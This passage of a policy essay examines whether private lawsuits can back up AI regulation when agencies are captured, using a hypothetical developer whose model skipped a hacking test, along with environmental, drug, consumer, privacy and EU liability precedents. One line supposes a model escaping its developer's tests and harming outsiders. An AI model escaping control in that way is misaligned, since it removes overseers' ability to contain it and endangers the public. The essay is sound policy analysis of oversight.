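The sixth premise of the backstop argument is that liability still works when the agency has failed. California could sue OpenAI without asking any federal agency, but many laws give an agency some control over other people's lawsuits. A company that captures such an agency may also gain protection from lawsuits. For liability to serve as a backstop, a private suit must therefore be able to succeed even if the agency does not want it to.

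Suppose a state lets Corvid's patients sue over the skipped test, but Corvid has captured the agency that runs the testing programme. Depending on the statute, the agency could stop the suit in four ways:

1. **Defining the duty.** The statute requires "the tests the agency prescribes", and the agency takes the hacking test off its list.
2. **Approving the model.** The agency certifies the model, and the certificate is a defence in court.
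3. **Suing first.** The agency sues Corvid itself and settles for a small sum, and the statute bars anyone else from suing over the same violation.
4. **Withholding permission.** The patients need the agency's consent to sue, and the agency never gives it.

Legislators can fix the permission problem with a deadline. In England, nobody can prosecute under the Bribery Act 2010 without the consent of a senior public prosecutor. American workers who allege discrimination also have to go first to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, but after 180 days they can demand a notice that lets them sue. They can sue even if the commission thinks they have no case.

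Taking the definition of the duty away from the agency is harder, because someone with technical knowledge has to write the tests. Negligence law usually treats an agency's standards as a minimum, so a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. Congress wrote the same principle into its car safety law, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a 1987 car with no driver's airbag. It ruled five to four against the suit because the Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices.

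California's SB 53 handles this risk better. A state office may let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

### The lawsuit Laidlaw arranged against itself

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river and has to measure and report what it discharges. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that such reporting duties help the government oversee polluters. They also help private plaintiffs, because the act makes the figures public, unlike incident reports under New York's RAISE Act.

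The act lets people sue a polluter if the pollution may harm their interests, and the court can impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury. The U.S. Code's section on *Citizen suits* restricts these suits in two main ways. Plaintiffs must give the polluter, the state and the EPA sixty days' notice, and they can't sue if the EPA or the state "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting" a court case to make the polluter comply. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has explained that the notice gives the company a chance to comply and reflects the government's primary role in enforcement. The bar on second suits spares companies from defending two cases over one violation.

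Laidlaw Environmental Services ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, with a permit that limited how much mercury it could release into the North Tyger River. The company repeatedly broke the limit, starting in 1987. In April 1992 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, gave notice that it would sue.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Laidlaw's lawyer responded by asking the state's environmental agency to sue the company. When the agency agreed, the lawyer drafted the complaint and paid the filing fee. On 9 June, the last day before the notice period ended, Laidlaw and the agency settled for $100,000 and a promise that Laidlaw would make "every effort" to comply with its permit.

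According to *Theme and Variations in Statutory Preclusions Against Successive Environmental Enforcement Actions* (2004), by the law professor Jeffrey Miller, the agency at first said it had no interest in going to court, but Laidlaw persuaded it by offering the largest penalty the state had ever collected for an environmental violation. Miller adds that the state had brought only two court cases against violators of the Clean Water Act, both at the violators' request. According to SCELP's *Water and Wetlands*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, one of Laidlaw's attorneys filed the agency's suit and minutes later took the settlement to a judge, who signed it. The act gives citizens a right to join the government's case if it is in federal court, but Laidlaw's case was in state court.

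Friends of the Earth sued anyway, three days after the settlement. ELR's *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Envtl. Servs. (TOC), Inc* (1995) records the federal trial court's ruling that the state had not diligently prosecuted Laidlaw, so the citizens could proceed. The judge pointed to Laidlaw's part in writing and filing the state's case, and to a settlement so hasty that the plaintiffs had no time to join. The judge was persuaded most by the fact that the agency had "failed to recover, or even to calculate, the economic benefit" of breaking the permit.

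The judge later calculated that benefit at $1,092,581. *Rekindling an Old Flame*, a law review note on the case, reports that the court counted 489 violations of the mercury limit between 1987 and 1995 and imposed a penalty of $405,800. An appeals court threw the case out because Laidlaw had by then come into compliance.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 without reviewing the ruling on diligence. It held that the plaintiffs could seek penalties payable to the Treasury because penalties discourage further violations, and that a polluter can't normally end a suit by complying after it begins. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2000) explains that the plaintiffs could sue because their members had stopped using the river out of reasonable concern, even without proof that the mercury had damaged it.

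Laidlaw is good evidence that a private suit can survive an agency's attempt to settle the matter cheaply, but the suit was slow and expensive. Nearly eight years passed between the notice and the Supreme Court's decision, and the case put the plaintiffs' lawyer, Bruce Terris, $2 million in debt before it ended. The two penalties together came to less than half of what the company had saved, although the judge also expected it to pay much of the plaintiffs' legal costs.

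The plaintiffs also depended on a judge willing to question the state's decisions. Miller examined more than 125 reported citizen suits, and in almost all of them citizens thought a state had acted too weakly. Where courts had ruled on diligence, a slight majority found the government diligent. In one case, a $3,500 payment for 71 admitted violations blocked a citizen suit. One judge described a state agency as a "pen pal", not a prosecutor, while another called similarly slow enforcement elsewhere "reasoned cooperative efforts". These cases show that companies can choose their enforcer, and Miller cites other polluters who had tried Laidlaw's method. But the sample doesn't show how often states are too lenient, because it includes only cases that somebody thought worth litigating.

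Legislators could let people sue over AI testing without any such bar. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* defends overlapping enforcement and points out that it is ubiquitous in American law, even though courts and scholars tend to consider duplicate suits costly and unfair. If legislators want a bar, Miller's interpretation of the Clean Water Act would be a good model. A government case would count as diligent only if it had brought about compliance or could reasonably be expected to. A settlement would not count if its penalty was too small to deter further violations.

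Copying the rest of the Clean Water Act would cause problems, however. The act allows suits against a polluter "alleged to be in violation", and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that this phrase does not cover violations wholly in the past. Corvid's breach is arguably over once it has released the untested model. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court rejected a suit under a different environmental law against a company that had complied during the notice period. Corvid could likewise wait for a notice, run the test in the next sixty days and avoid a federal suit. An AI statute would have to cover past violations expressly and let plaintiffs sue in state court.

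### When the agency has approved the product

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its strictest procedure, in which staff spend an average of 1,200 hours on each application. A 1976 act of Congress forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this covers the duties juries enforce in ordinary injury suits. (The Riegels might have lost anyway, since the doctor had inflated the balloon beyond its rated pressure.)

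Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. She argued that the label should have warned against the injection method the clinic used. The FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld her award 6–3. Congress had not written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and the FDA's rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval.

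Levine could sue and Riegel couldn't mainly because Congress had worded the two laws differently. The FDA had also tried to stop suits like Levine's by declaring, in the introduction to a 2006 labelling rule, that its approval of a label barred them. The Court gave this declaration no weight because the agency had reversed its earlier position without a good explanation or any chance for the public to comment. If the Court had deferred to the FDA, a captured agency could have ended a whole class of lawsuits by declaring them barred in the introduction to a rule.

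Riegel fared worse than Levine, but the Court still allowed state suits over a breach of the FDA's own requirements. Under a similar rule for AI, the patients could sue if the agency required a hacking test and Corvid skipped it, even if the agency took no action. Liability would remain a remedy for lax enforcement but not for weak standards, because the patients could not argue that the agency should have required a better test.

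A 1995 Michigan law protected drug companies from product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had bribed an official or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. But in 2004 a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs generally couldn't use the fraud exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud, because state courts would otherwise be policing fraud against the FDA. An exception for fraud on an agency is of little use to victims if only the agency can establish that the fraud took place. Another appeals court disagreed with the 2004 ruling, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

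No American agency approves frontier AI models, so Corvid has no approval to present as a defence. It could tell a jury that the federal testing centre had evaluated its model, but the jury could disregard the evaluation.

### Why anyone would want approval to be a defence

Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer make the economic case for such defences in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013). The risk of a mistaken verdict can stop a company from doing something useful. The loss is greatest where the public would gain much more from a product than the company would. A regulator can reduce the risk by checking the company's precautions in advance and protecting it from some or all liability if they are adequate.

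Suppose a new medical model would earn Corvid $10 million and be worth another $90 million to its users. Even with every sensible precaution, it has a 5% chance of doing $600 million of harm, an expected harm of $30 million. Releasing it would therefore benefit society by $70 million on average. But if courts would wrongly find Corvid careless after half of such accidents, Corvid expects to pay $15 million in damages, which is more than its profit, so it drops the model. If an honest regulator's approval bars the suit, Corvid releases it.

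Suppose the regulator is captured and approves the model without the precautions. Their absence raises the chance of an accident to 20%. The expected harm is then $120 million, so society loses $20 million on average. Corvid releases the model anyway, because it can't be sued. Without the defence, $120 million in expected damages would have stopped it.

With these numbers, the defence is worth having unless the chance of capture is above about 78%, because the gain from an honest approval is much larger than the loss from a corrupt one. That threshold falls sharply if the missing precautions would have kept an accident from spreading. If an accident without them does $6 billion of harm, a corrupt approval costs society $1.1 billion on average, and the defence is worth having only if the chance of capture is below about 6%. The case for protecting approved companies is therefore reasonable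 for ordinary products and much weaker for models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that in some situations compliance should only reduce the penalty. A legislature could also make approval create a presumption of reasonable care, which plaintiffs could rebut with evidence such as Corvid's test logs. Corvid would face less risk of a mistaken verdict, and a judge or jury could still find that the approval was worthless.

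### Private certifiers

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in 2025 to replace the regulator with competing private certifiers. The mechanism in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which checks the developer against its own published standards and audits it every year.
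3. Victims can't sue a certified developer in tort over harm from other people's misuse of its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the private body's licence.

This would be a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it holds a certificate or meets a stated standard. Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity, whose providers generally aren't liable for crimes customers commit with them. Ball also shares Frazier's worry about judges without technical expertise.

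Ball's proposal would block the clinics' negligence suit unless they could show something worse than ordinary carelessness, because a criminal used Corvid's model to write the worm. But the proposal doesn't protect developers from liability under statutes, so a law that let the patients sue over the skipped test would still work. It also doesn't protect them when a model escapes from the company's own tests and harms outsiders. Legislators could therefore enact both Ball's proposal and a statutory backstop, although developers would then get less relief from lawsuits than Ball intends.

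Ball argues that a central regulator is vulnerable to capture because it is a monopoly. Anyone who wants to slow AI down or weaken its rules has to win over only one office, and a developer given pointless rules can't switch to another regulator. Private bodies would have to compete on cost and methods. They might also be better funded. Ball points out that the federal bureau enforcing export controls on AI chips had bipartisan support but not enough money.

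One objection is that Corvid would choose the most lenient certifier. Gujarat had this problem when polluters chose and paid their own auditors. Ball answers that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer under that certifier loses protection. Corvid therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its protection because of a careless rival.

That threat works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. If one certifier covers four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence exposes all four to lawsuits, and all four will lobby against it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. But the commission would have few other tools, because Ball does not want it to have broad rulemaking powers. Limiting those powers gives lobbyists fewer decisions to influence, but a single public body would still make the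 most important one, whether to revoke a licence.

The exception for deceit and gross negligence is a better protection against capture, provided courts decide when it applies. Plaintiffs could then defeat a certificate without persuading the certifier or the commission that it had made a mistake. If they first needed a finding from either body, they would be in the same position as the patients in Michigan.

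Ball drew on an older proposal. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls for governments to require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies regulated. Under their plan, elected governments set the results they want, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to find the best technical methods for achieving them. The government audits the private regulators against those results. Unlike Ball's scheme, theirs is mandatory for developers.

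Auditing private regulators' results works well for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. A regulator that ignores biological weapons may have the same perfect record as a careful one for years.

Credit rating agencies, one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised certain agencies, and many regulations relied on their ratings. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A rating could look sound as long as house prices kept rising. According to the federal commission that investigated the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year.

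An SEC rule also exempted the rating agencies from liability as experts when companies quoted their ratings in documents for selling securities to the public, until Congress repealed it in 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. This threatened to halt sales of securities backed by car loans and similar debts, because SEC rules required the offering documents for those securities to disclose ratings. Within days, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against issuers who left the ratings out, and the agencies avoided the new liability. The SEC had a respectable reason, since a frozen credit market would have hurt the public. An AI commission would face similar pressure if revoking a certifier's licence might make developers withdraw their models.

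The Justice Department and a group of states eventually sued over the ratings under other laws, including a 1989 statute on bank fraud. The SEC's recognition of the rating agencies was no defence under those laws. Standard & Poor's settled for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a version of Ball's idea into law. In its original form, the attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and developers they certified would have gained protection in some suits over personal injury and property damage. The attorney general is also the only official who can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so a company that captured that office could have weakened both certification and enforcement of the main penalties. In 2025 legislators passed SB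 53 but not SB 813, and SB 53 doesn't protect certified developers from tort suits.

### Whether agencies do less when citizens can sue

Private suits can also affect the agency. Officials may leave violations to private lawyers, and the suits then replace some of the enforcement they were meant to support. Officials may also work harder to avoid embarrassment. Counting cases is a poor way to tell which happens, because a factory that pollutes heavily is likely to attract both inspectors and citizen suits.

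Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, dealt with this problem by using differences between courts. If some courts favour citizen suits for reasons unrelated to a factory's pollution, a researcher can compare public enforcement where citizens are more and less likely to sue. Langpap and Shimshack found that citizen suits led to more public monitoring but significantly fewer public sanctions.

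Both effects make sense under the Clean Water Act. A notice tells officials about a possible violation, which gives them a reason to inspect. But if citizens then sue, officials can use their own lawyers on another case. The finding doesn't by itself mean that polluters faced lower penalties overall, because penalties from citizen suits have to be added to those from public enforcement.

An earlier model, *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), suggests that a regulator uses all its enforcement power when polluters expect a low penalty from citizen suits, and relies more on citizens as the expected penalty rises. If legislators give Corvid's patients large statutory damages, the agency may therefore bring fewer cases of its own. That would be sensible for violations the patients can see, but dangerous for tests that Corvid skips in secret, which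 only an inspector or an employee is likely to discover.

This kind of displacement is mainly a drawback while the agency still works, because a captured agency that imposes no sanctions has none to withdraw. The backstop's benefit comes when officials no longer want to enforce the law. Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, found that citizen suits are an important constraint on environmental agencies when a president's ideology conflicts with the statutes the agencies are supposed to carry out. Such a conflict isn't necessarily capture, but in both cases plaintiffs face officials who would prefer them not to sue.

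## Copying liability statutes across states

The last premise of the backstop argument is that a liability statute copied across states is harder to disable than a single law. A company that has stopped one state from enforcing the statute still faces every other state that passed the same text, each with its own attorney general, courts and possible plaintiffs.

Even one effective enforcer can protect people in other states, because a frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If Corvid tests its model for hacking ability to avoid a lawsuit in Illinois, its customers in Texas also benefit from the test.

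### The arithmetic of several enforcers

Suppose five states have the same statute, and Corvid has a 70% chance of blocking enforcement in any one of them, perhaps by helping to elect a friendly attorney general or by persuading legislators to amend the law. If events in one state have no effect on the others, the chance that Corvid blocks all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The four extra copies raise the chance that somebody can enforce the law from 30% to 83%.

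But Congress could block all five at once by preempting them. If there is a 30% chance of that, the chance that nobody can enforce the law is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17 ≈ 0.42.

More copies then help only a little. Ten states would bring the figure down to 0.32, and no number of states could bring it below 0.3. Halving the risk from Congress, to 15%, would bring the figure to 0.29 with only five states.

One state's legislature and courts aren't independent of another's. The same trade associations lobby in most state capitals, often with the same arguments. Identical statutes contain identical loopholes, so a lawyer who finds one in California can use it in New York. And if the US Supreme Court decides that one state's text violates the Constitution, the copies are unenforceable too.

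Suppose there is an even chance that the industry gets its preferred wording into the text that all five states copy. If it does, Corvid has a 90% chance of blocking enforcement in each state, and otherwise 50%. The average is still 70%, but the chance that Corvid blocks all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31,

which is nearly double the earlier figure. With the 30% risk from Congress added, it is 0.52. On average, one and a half of the five states can still enforce the law before Congress acts, exactly as before, but it is much more likely that none can. All these percentages are invented, but the calculation suggests that people who want a backstop should worry at least as much about the first text and about Congress as about the number of states.

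States can also do things together that one state can't do alone. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and other states followed with similar claims. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. A state with few lawyers could join a case that others had prepared. The drawback was that one settlement ended nearly all the remaining state cases, so its terms mattered far more than those of any single case.

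### Little FTC Acts

Consumer protection is the longest American precedent for copying statutes that let people sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938, but consumers can't sue under the federal act. *Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?* (Butler and Wright, 2011) recounts the heavy criticism the agency drew in the late 1960s. An American Bar Association commission, the legal scholar Richard Posner and investigators working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader all published damaging reports on it. Posner called it "rudderless; poorly managed and poorly staffed; obsessed with trivia". Critics also accused the agency of political favouritism and regulatory capture, so the state laws that followed were partly a backstop to the FTC.

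The FTC itself encouraged them. According to Pridgen (2015), in *Wrecking Ball Disguised as Law Reform*, its officials wanted the states to help protect consumers at a time when the agency looked weak. The FTC developed a model law, and the Council of State Governments published it in 1967 and revised it in 1969 and 1970. The 1970 text worked as follows:

1. A state chose one of three definitions of illegal conduct. The first repeated the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the second covered only false, misleading or deceptive practices, and the third listed specific tricks and ended with a general ban.
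2. The attorney general could investigate, seek court orders and recover money for consumers.
3. A consumer who had lost money could sue for the loss or $200, whichever was greater. Class actions were possible, and the court could award lawyers' fees.

Twenty states initially adopted the first definition, and 26 states and territories adopted the third. None adopted the model law's second definition. By 1981 every state had some kind of consumer protection statute, and people called those based on the federal wording "little FTC Acts".

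Private suits spread more slowly than the consumer protection statutes themselves. Pridgen explains that states at first seemed likely to rely on their own officials for enforcement, and that most of them added private suits between 1970 and 1980. Massachusetts did so in 1969, when its attorney general predicted that the state's lawyers would become "a host of new consumer protectors". Iowa was the last state to let consumers sue, about forty years later. A state can therefore add private suits to a statute that first lacked them, although in some states this took a long time.

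The copies also remained tied to the agency they were meant to supplement. Under the model law, state courts had to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and 28 states' laws referred to the FTC when Butler and Wright wrote. Consistency across states helps businesses, but if a captured FTC decided that a trick was not deceptive, judges in many states might follow it.

Butler and Wright tested how closely private cases matched the FTC's standards. They recruited five experts, four of whom had held senior posts in the FTC's consumer protection bureau, two under Democratic and two under Republican administrations. The experts read one-page case summaries with the names removed and judged whether the conduct was unfair or deceptive by the FTC's standards, and whether the FTC would have acted. One summary described a man who resold a house after allegedly learning that it had termites,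 and signed a form saying he knew of none.

| Cases | Number | Illegal by FTC standards | FTC would probably act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of state-law cases | 50 | 22% | 12% |
| Cases that consumers clearly won | 50 | 62% | 20% |
| Cases the FTC had brought itself | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Butler and Wright conclude that private suits under the state acts serve a different purpose from the FTC's, and that some of these suits may punish useful business conduct.

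The 22% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Consumers had clearly won only two of the 44 finished cases in the random sample, so the figure mostly describes claims that hadn't succeeded in court either. The summaries may also have left out facts that mattered. The results for the 50 winning cases are more useful. The experts thought the conduct was illegal in 31 of them but that the FTC would have acted in only ten, which leaves 21 where consumers won against illegal conduct that the FTC probably wouldn't have pursued. Butler and Wright accept that this gives some support to the idea that private suits fill a gap.

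The other 19 cases that plaintiffs won are harder to defend, because the experts considered the companies' conduct legal under federal standards. Whether those rulings were mistakes depends on whether the FTC's standards are right, and an agency's standards are a poor measure of a law that exists in case the agency is captured.

The study began at the Searle Civil Justice Institute, which was then at Northwestern University and later moved to George Mason University. The institute's parent centre started with a grant from Daniel C. Searle, who had run a drug company, and has received money from outside organisations, according to the Northwestern University Center on Law, Business, and Economics. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *State Consumer Protection Acts and Costs to Consumers* (2011), a follow-up study, lists senior lawyers from AT&T, Walmart, Pfizer and General Electric among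 the institute's overseers, along with several judges and a dean for public interest law. Another was a partner at Shook Hardy & Bacon, where Goldberg and Hansen, the critics of private suits over AI, work. The follow-up mentions research sponsors but doesn't name them in its opening pages. Businesses that face these lawsuits had an interest in the results, but the study's use of a balanced panel and hidden names makes it more credible than its backers alone would suggest.

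Private suits became more common as states made them easier to bring. The *Searle Center Preliminary Report on State Consumer Protection Acts* (Wright, 2009) reports that published decisions under the state acts rose by 119% between 2000 and 2007. The 2011 study linked laws more favourable to plaintiffs with car insurance premiums about $18 a year higher. It didn't measure what consumers gained from these laws, and it found that the first steps towards them may have lowered premiums.

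Opponents of liability statutes can also copy bills from state to state. Pridgen describes a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes limited government. The act would in effect end private enforcement in any state that adopted it. Legislators who rely on copying therefore have to defend the law in many states for decades.

### Privacy laws built on an industry draft

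In 2021 Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a general law on consumer data. It lets people opt out of certain uses of their data, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Amazon drafted the bill, according to *The Amazon lobbyists who kill US consumer privacy protections*, a Reuters investigation by Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra based on the company's confidential documents. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2023) adds that an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Dave Marsden. Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.

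The digital rights group EFF traced the Virginia bill that Amazon helped write to one in Washington State that technology companies had backed. When Washington legislators considered a version in 2019, a Microsoft policy director marked up the final draft and crossed out parts he disliked, according to Zeng and colleagues. The state attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out, and the bill failed anyway. The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* calls Virginia's law "partially written by Amazon", which is probably the safest description, since some of its wording came from the earlier Washington bill.

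The text spread quickly. In April 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* identified 14 states with bills that used the same framework or a weaker one. By July 2025, 17 states had laws of the kind the industry favored, according to *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC campaigns for stronger laws, so that classification is its own judgment, but anyone can check that these laws don't give people a general right to sue over privacy violations.

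The State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, did much of the promotion. Politico (2024) found that it lobbied in at least 32 states and that its lawyer, Andrew Kingman, worked against tougher rules or for friendlier ones in at least 22. R.J. Cross of the advocacy group PIRG told The Record that the coalition formed in 2008, shortly after Illinois passed its biometric privacy law, and that it had got private suits removed in "just about" every state where it lobbied. Sara Love, a Maryland legislator, noticed that several groups with different names represented the same companies. If one coalition can remove the same clause in state after state, the chances of blocking enforcement in each state are not independent.

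In 2020, Connecticut Senate majority leader Bob Duff introduced a privacy bill with a private right of action. It failed, as did a revised version in 2021. The law that passed in 2022 had no private right of action, and its sponsor said talks with Kingman had shaped it. A Consumer Reports representative said the organisation had supported it only to prevent something weaker. Lobbyists then offered Connecticut's law to other Democratic states as a model.

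Legislators sometimes resisted the industry's suggestions. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, chose to copy Connecticut's law after the industry suggested Utah's weaker one. Lobbyists agreed, then tried to weaken it. But Zolnikov had seen testimony in which a lobbyist told Maryland's legislators that companies would fully support the Connecticut text without changes. Montana passed a relatively strong law. Legislators, too, can share information across state lines, which makes it harder for companies to promise different things in different states.

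Whether this was regulatory capture depends on what would have happened otherwise. The industry's influence is well documented, including by the Reuters reporters and by Zeng and colleagues. But people in Virginia have more rights over their data than they had in 2020, and without industry support the state might have passed no law. Capture better describes what happened in Connecticut, where there was a stronger bill for comparison.

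Both precedents suggest that copying a statute spreads its omissions along with its provisions. States added private suits to their consumer laws during a decade when the consumer movement was strong and the FTC wanted state help. But advocates who hope to add private suits to state privacy laws face a coalition whose main aims include blocking such suits.

### Copying in AI law

By December 2025, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had shared their own model chatbot bill with lawmakers in several states, according to Privacy Daily's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With 'People-First' Model* (2025). More than 70 organisations endorsed the bill when it came out in January. Winters, Williams and Bouffard explain in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) that they reused language from existing laws and bills where they could, and put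 brackets where each state should add its own details. They also tried to make the bill withstand constitutional challenges, because industry groups have sued over other technology laws. This is especially important for a model bill, because companies that win a challenge in one state can use the same arguments against every copy.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is based on the model. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It is now before the Assembly's appropriations committee. The bill would treat chatbots as products and make providers strictly liable for injuries to users. Each violation of its specific rules, such as limits on using chat logs for advertising, could bring a civil penalty of $5,000. Users could also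 sue for their actual losses and legal costs.

A5607 would create a private right of action, but it wouldn't do much for the people harmed by Corvid's model. The duty is to prevent injury "to a user", and neither the clinics nor their patients were using the model that wrote the worm. The bill also doesn't offer a fixed sum to people who can't prove a loss. If other states copy A5607, they will copy these limits too, unless someone fixes them first.

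The two leading frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became more alike through amendment. CCIA, a technology trade association that opposed both, listed the differences between SB 53 and the RAISE bill then awaiting the governor's decision in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025).

| | SB 53 | RAISE bill, October 2025 | RAISE Act, final text |
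|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe** | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| **Central duty** | Publish a risk framework and follow it | Put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk | Publish a risk framework and follow it |
| **Usual deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's legislators dropped the duty to prevent unreasonable risk, which a court could have applied even to a developer whose framework promised very little. They kept their shorter deadline and didn't copy California's protection for employees who report risks. The two states' maximum penalties also became similar. A frontier developer now answers to two attorneys general, which provides some protection if one of them gives in to pressure. But a third state that copied the shared text would also leave out private suits over the safety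 duties.

### Whether many state laws burden small firms

Technology companies share Frazier's objection that varied state laws are hardest on small firms. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association that represents large technology companies, made this argument about privacy laws to The Record. The objection is reasonable, even though it is convenient for large companies. If a lawyer charges $50,000 to work out what one state's AI law requires, a start-up would pay $250,000 for five different laws but little more than $50,000 for five identical ones.

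Identical statutes don't entirely remove the burden of complying with different states' laws, because judges may interpret the same words differently and legislators may amend them. Butler and Wright note that consumer laws now vary greatly even among states that started with the same model act. If five states adopted the same statute, a company that skipped one test would also violate all five laws and might have to pay five penalties. Legislators could let courts consider what the company had already paid in other states.

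The objection is weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for A5607, which also covers businesses that offer somebody else's chatbot. A shop with a chatbot on its website might have to follow the law of every state where its customers live.

Love, the Maryland legislator, was at first convinced by the industry's plea for consistency. But the same companies manage to adapt to European rules, so she concluded that they were using consistency as an excuse for weak language. States can partly separate consistency from weak language by copying each other's duties while choosing their own enforcement. Corvid would run the same test in every state, and a private right of action in Illinois would cost it nothing if it ran the test. Varied enforcement would also make the laws harder to disable all at once,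 because a company that had captured every attorney general would still face private plaintiffs in some states.

### One liability law for 27 countries

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires all 27 member states to write the same liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that go on sale after that date, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm caused by a defect.

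A victim's case would work roughly as follows:

1. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.
2. If the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
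4. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

These rules would help a European patient who was injured because Corvid's worm delayed an operation. The patient could ask for Corvid's test logs, and Corvid couldn't escape liability for a defect just because a criminal also contributed to the harm. But only individuals can claim, so the clinics couldn't recover the cost of their computers. Nobody could sue over a skipped test that caused no harm, and the directive contains no fixed damages or civil penalties.

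American states can decline to copy a statute or repeal it later, but EU countries must put directives into national law and keep them there. The European Commission can sue a country that misses the deadline in the EU's Court of Justice. France put the first product liability directive into law in 1998, ten years after the deadline, and in 2002 the court ruled that the French version went too far in favour of consumers. The new directive likewise forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, except where it expressly allows them to differ.

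This gives victims 27 sets of courts, which a company can't easily disable one by one, but the law itself depends on a single legislative process. When the Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025, people in every member state simultaneously lost the prospect of that law. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the EU has lowered the separate risk in each state by accepting a larger risk in Brussels that all of them share.

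### Federal preemption

In the United States, liability statutes copied from state to state share the risk that Congress will override them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on that list, and directed officials to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 stayed in force, but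 states that depend on federal money may hesitate to copy it.

National standards for protecting whistleblowers, like those in the House discussion draft from June 2026, can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. A floor would strengthen liability as a backstop, since employees in every state would be protected if they reported a skipped test. A ceiling would replace several sets of rules with one, so lobbyists would need to weaken only that set.

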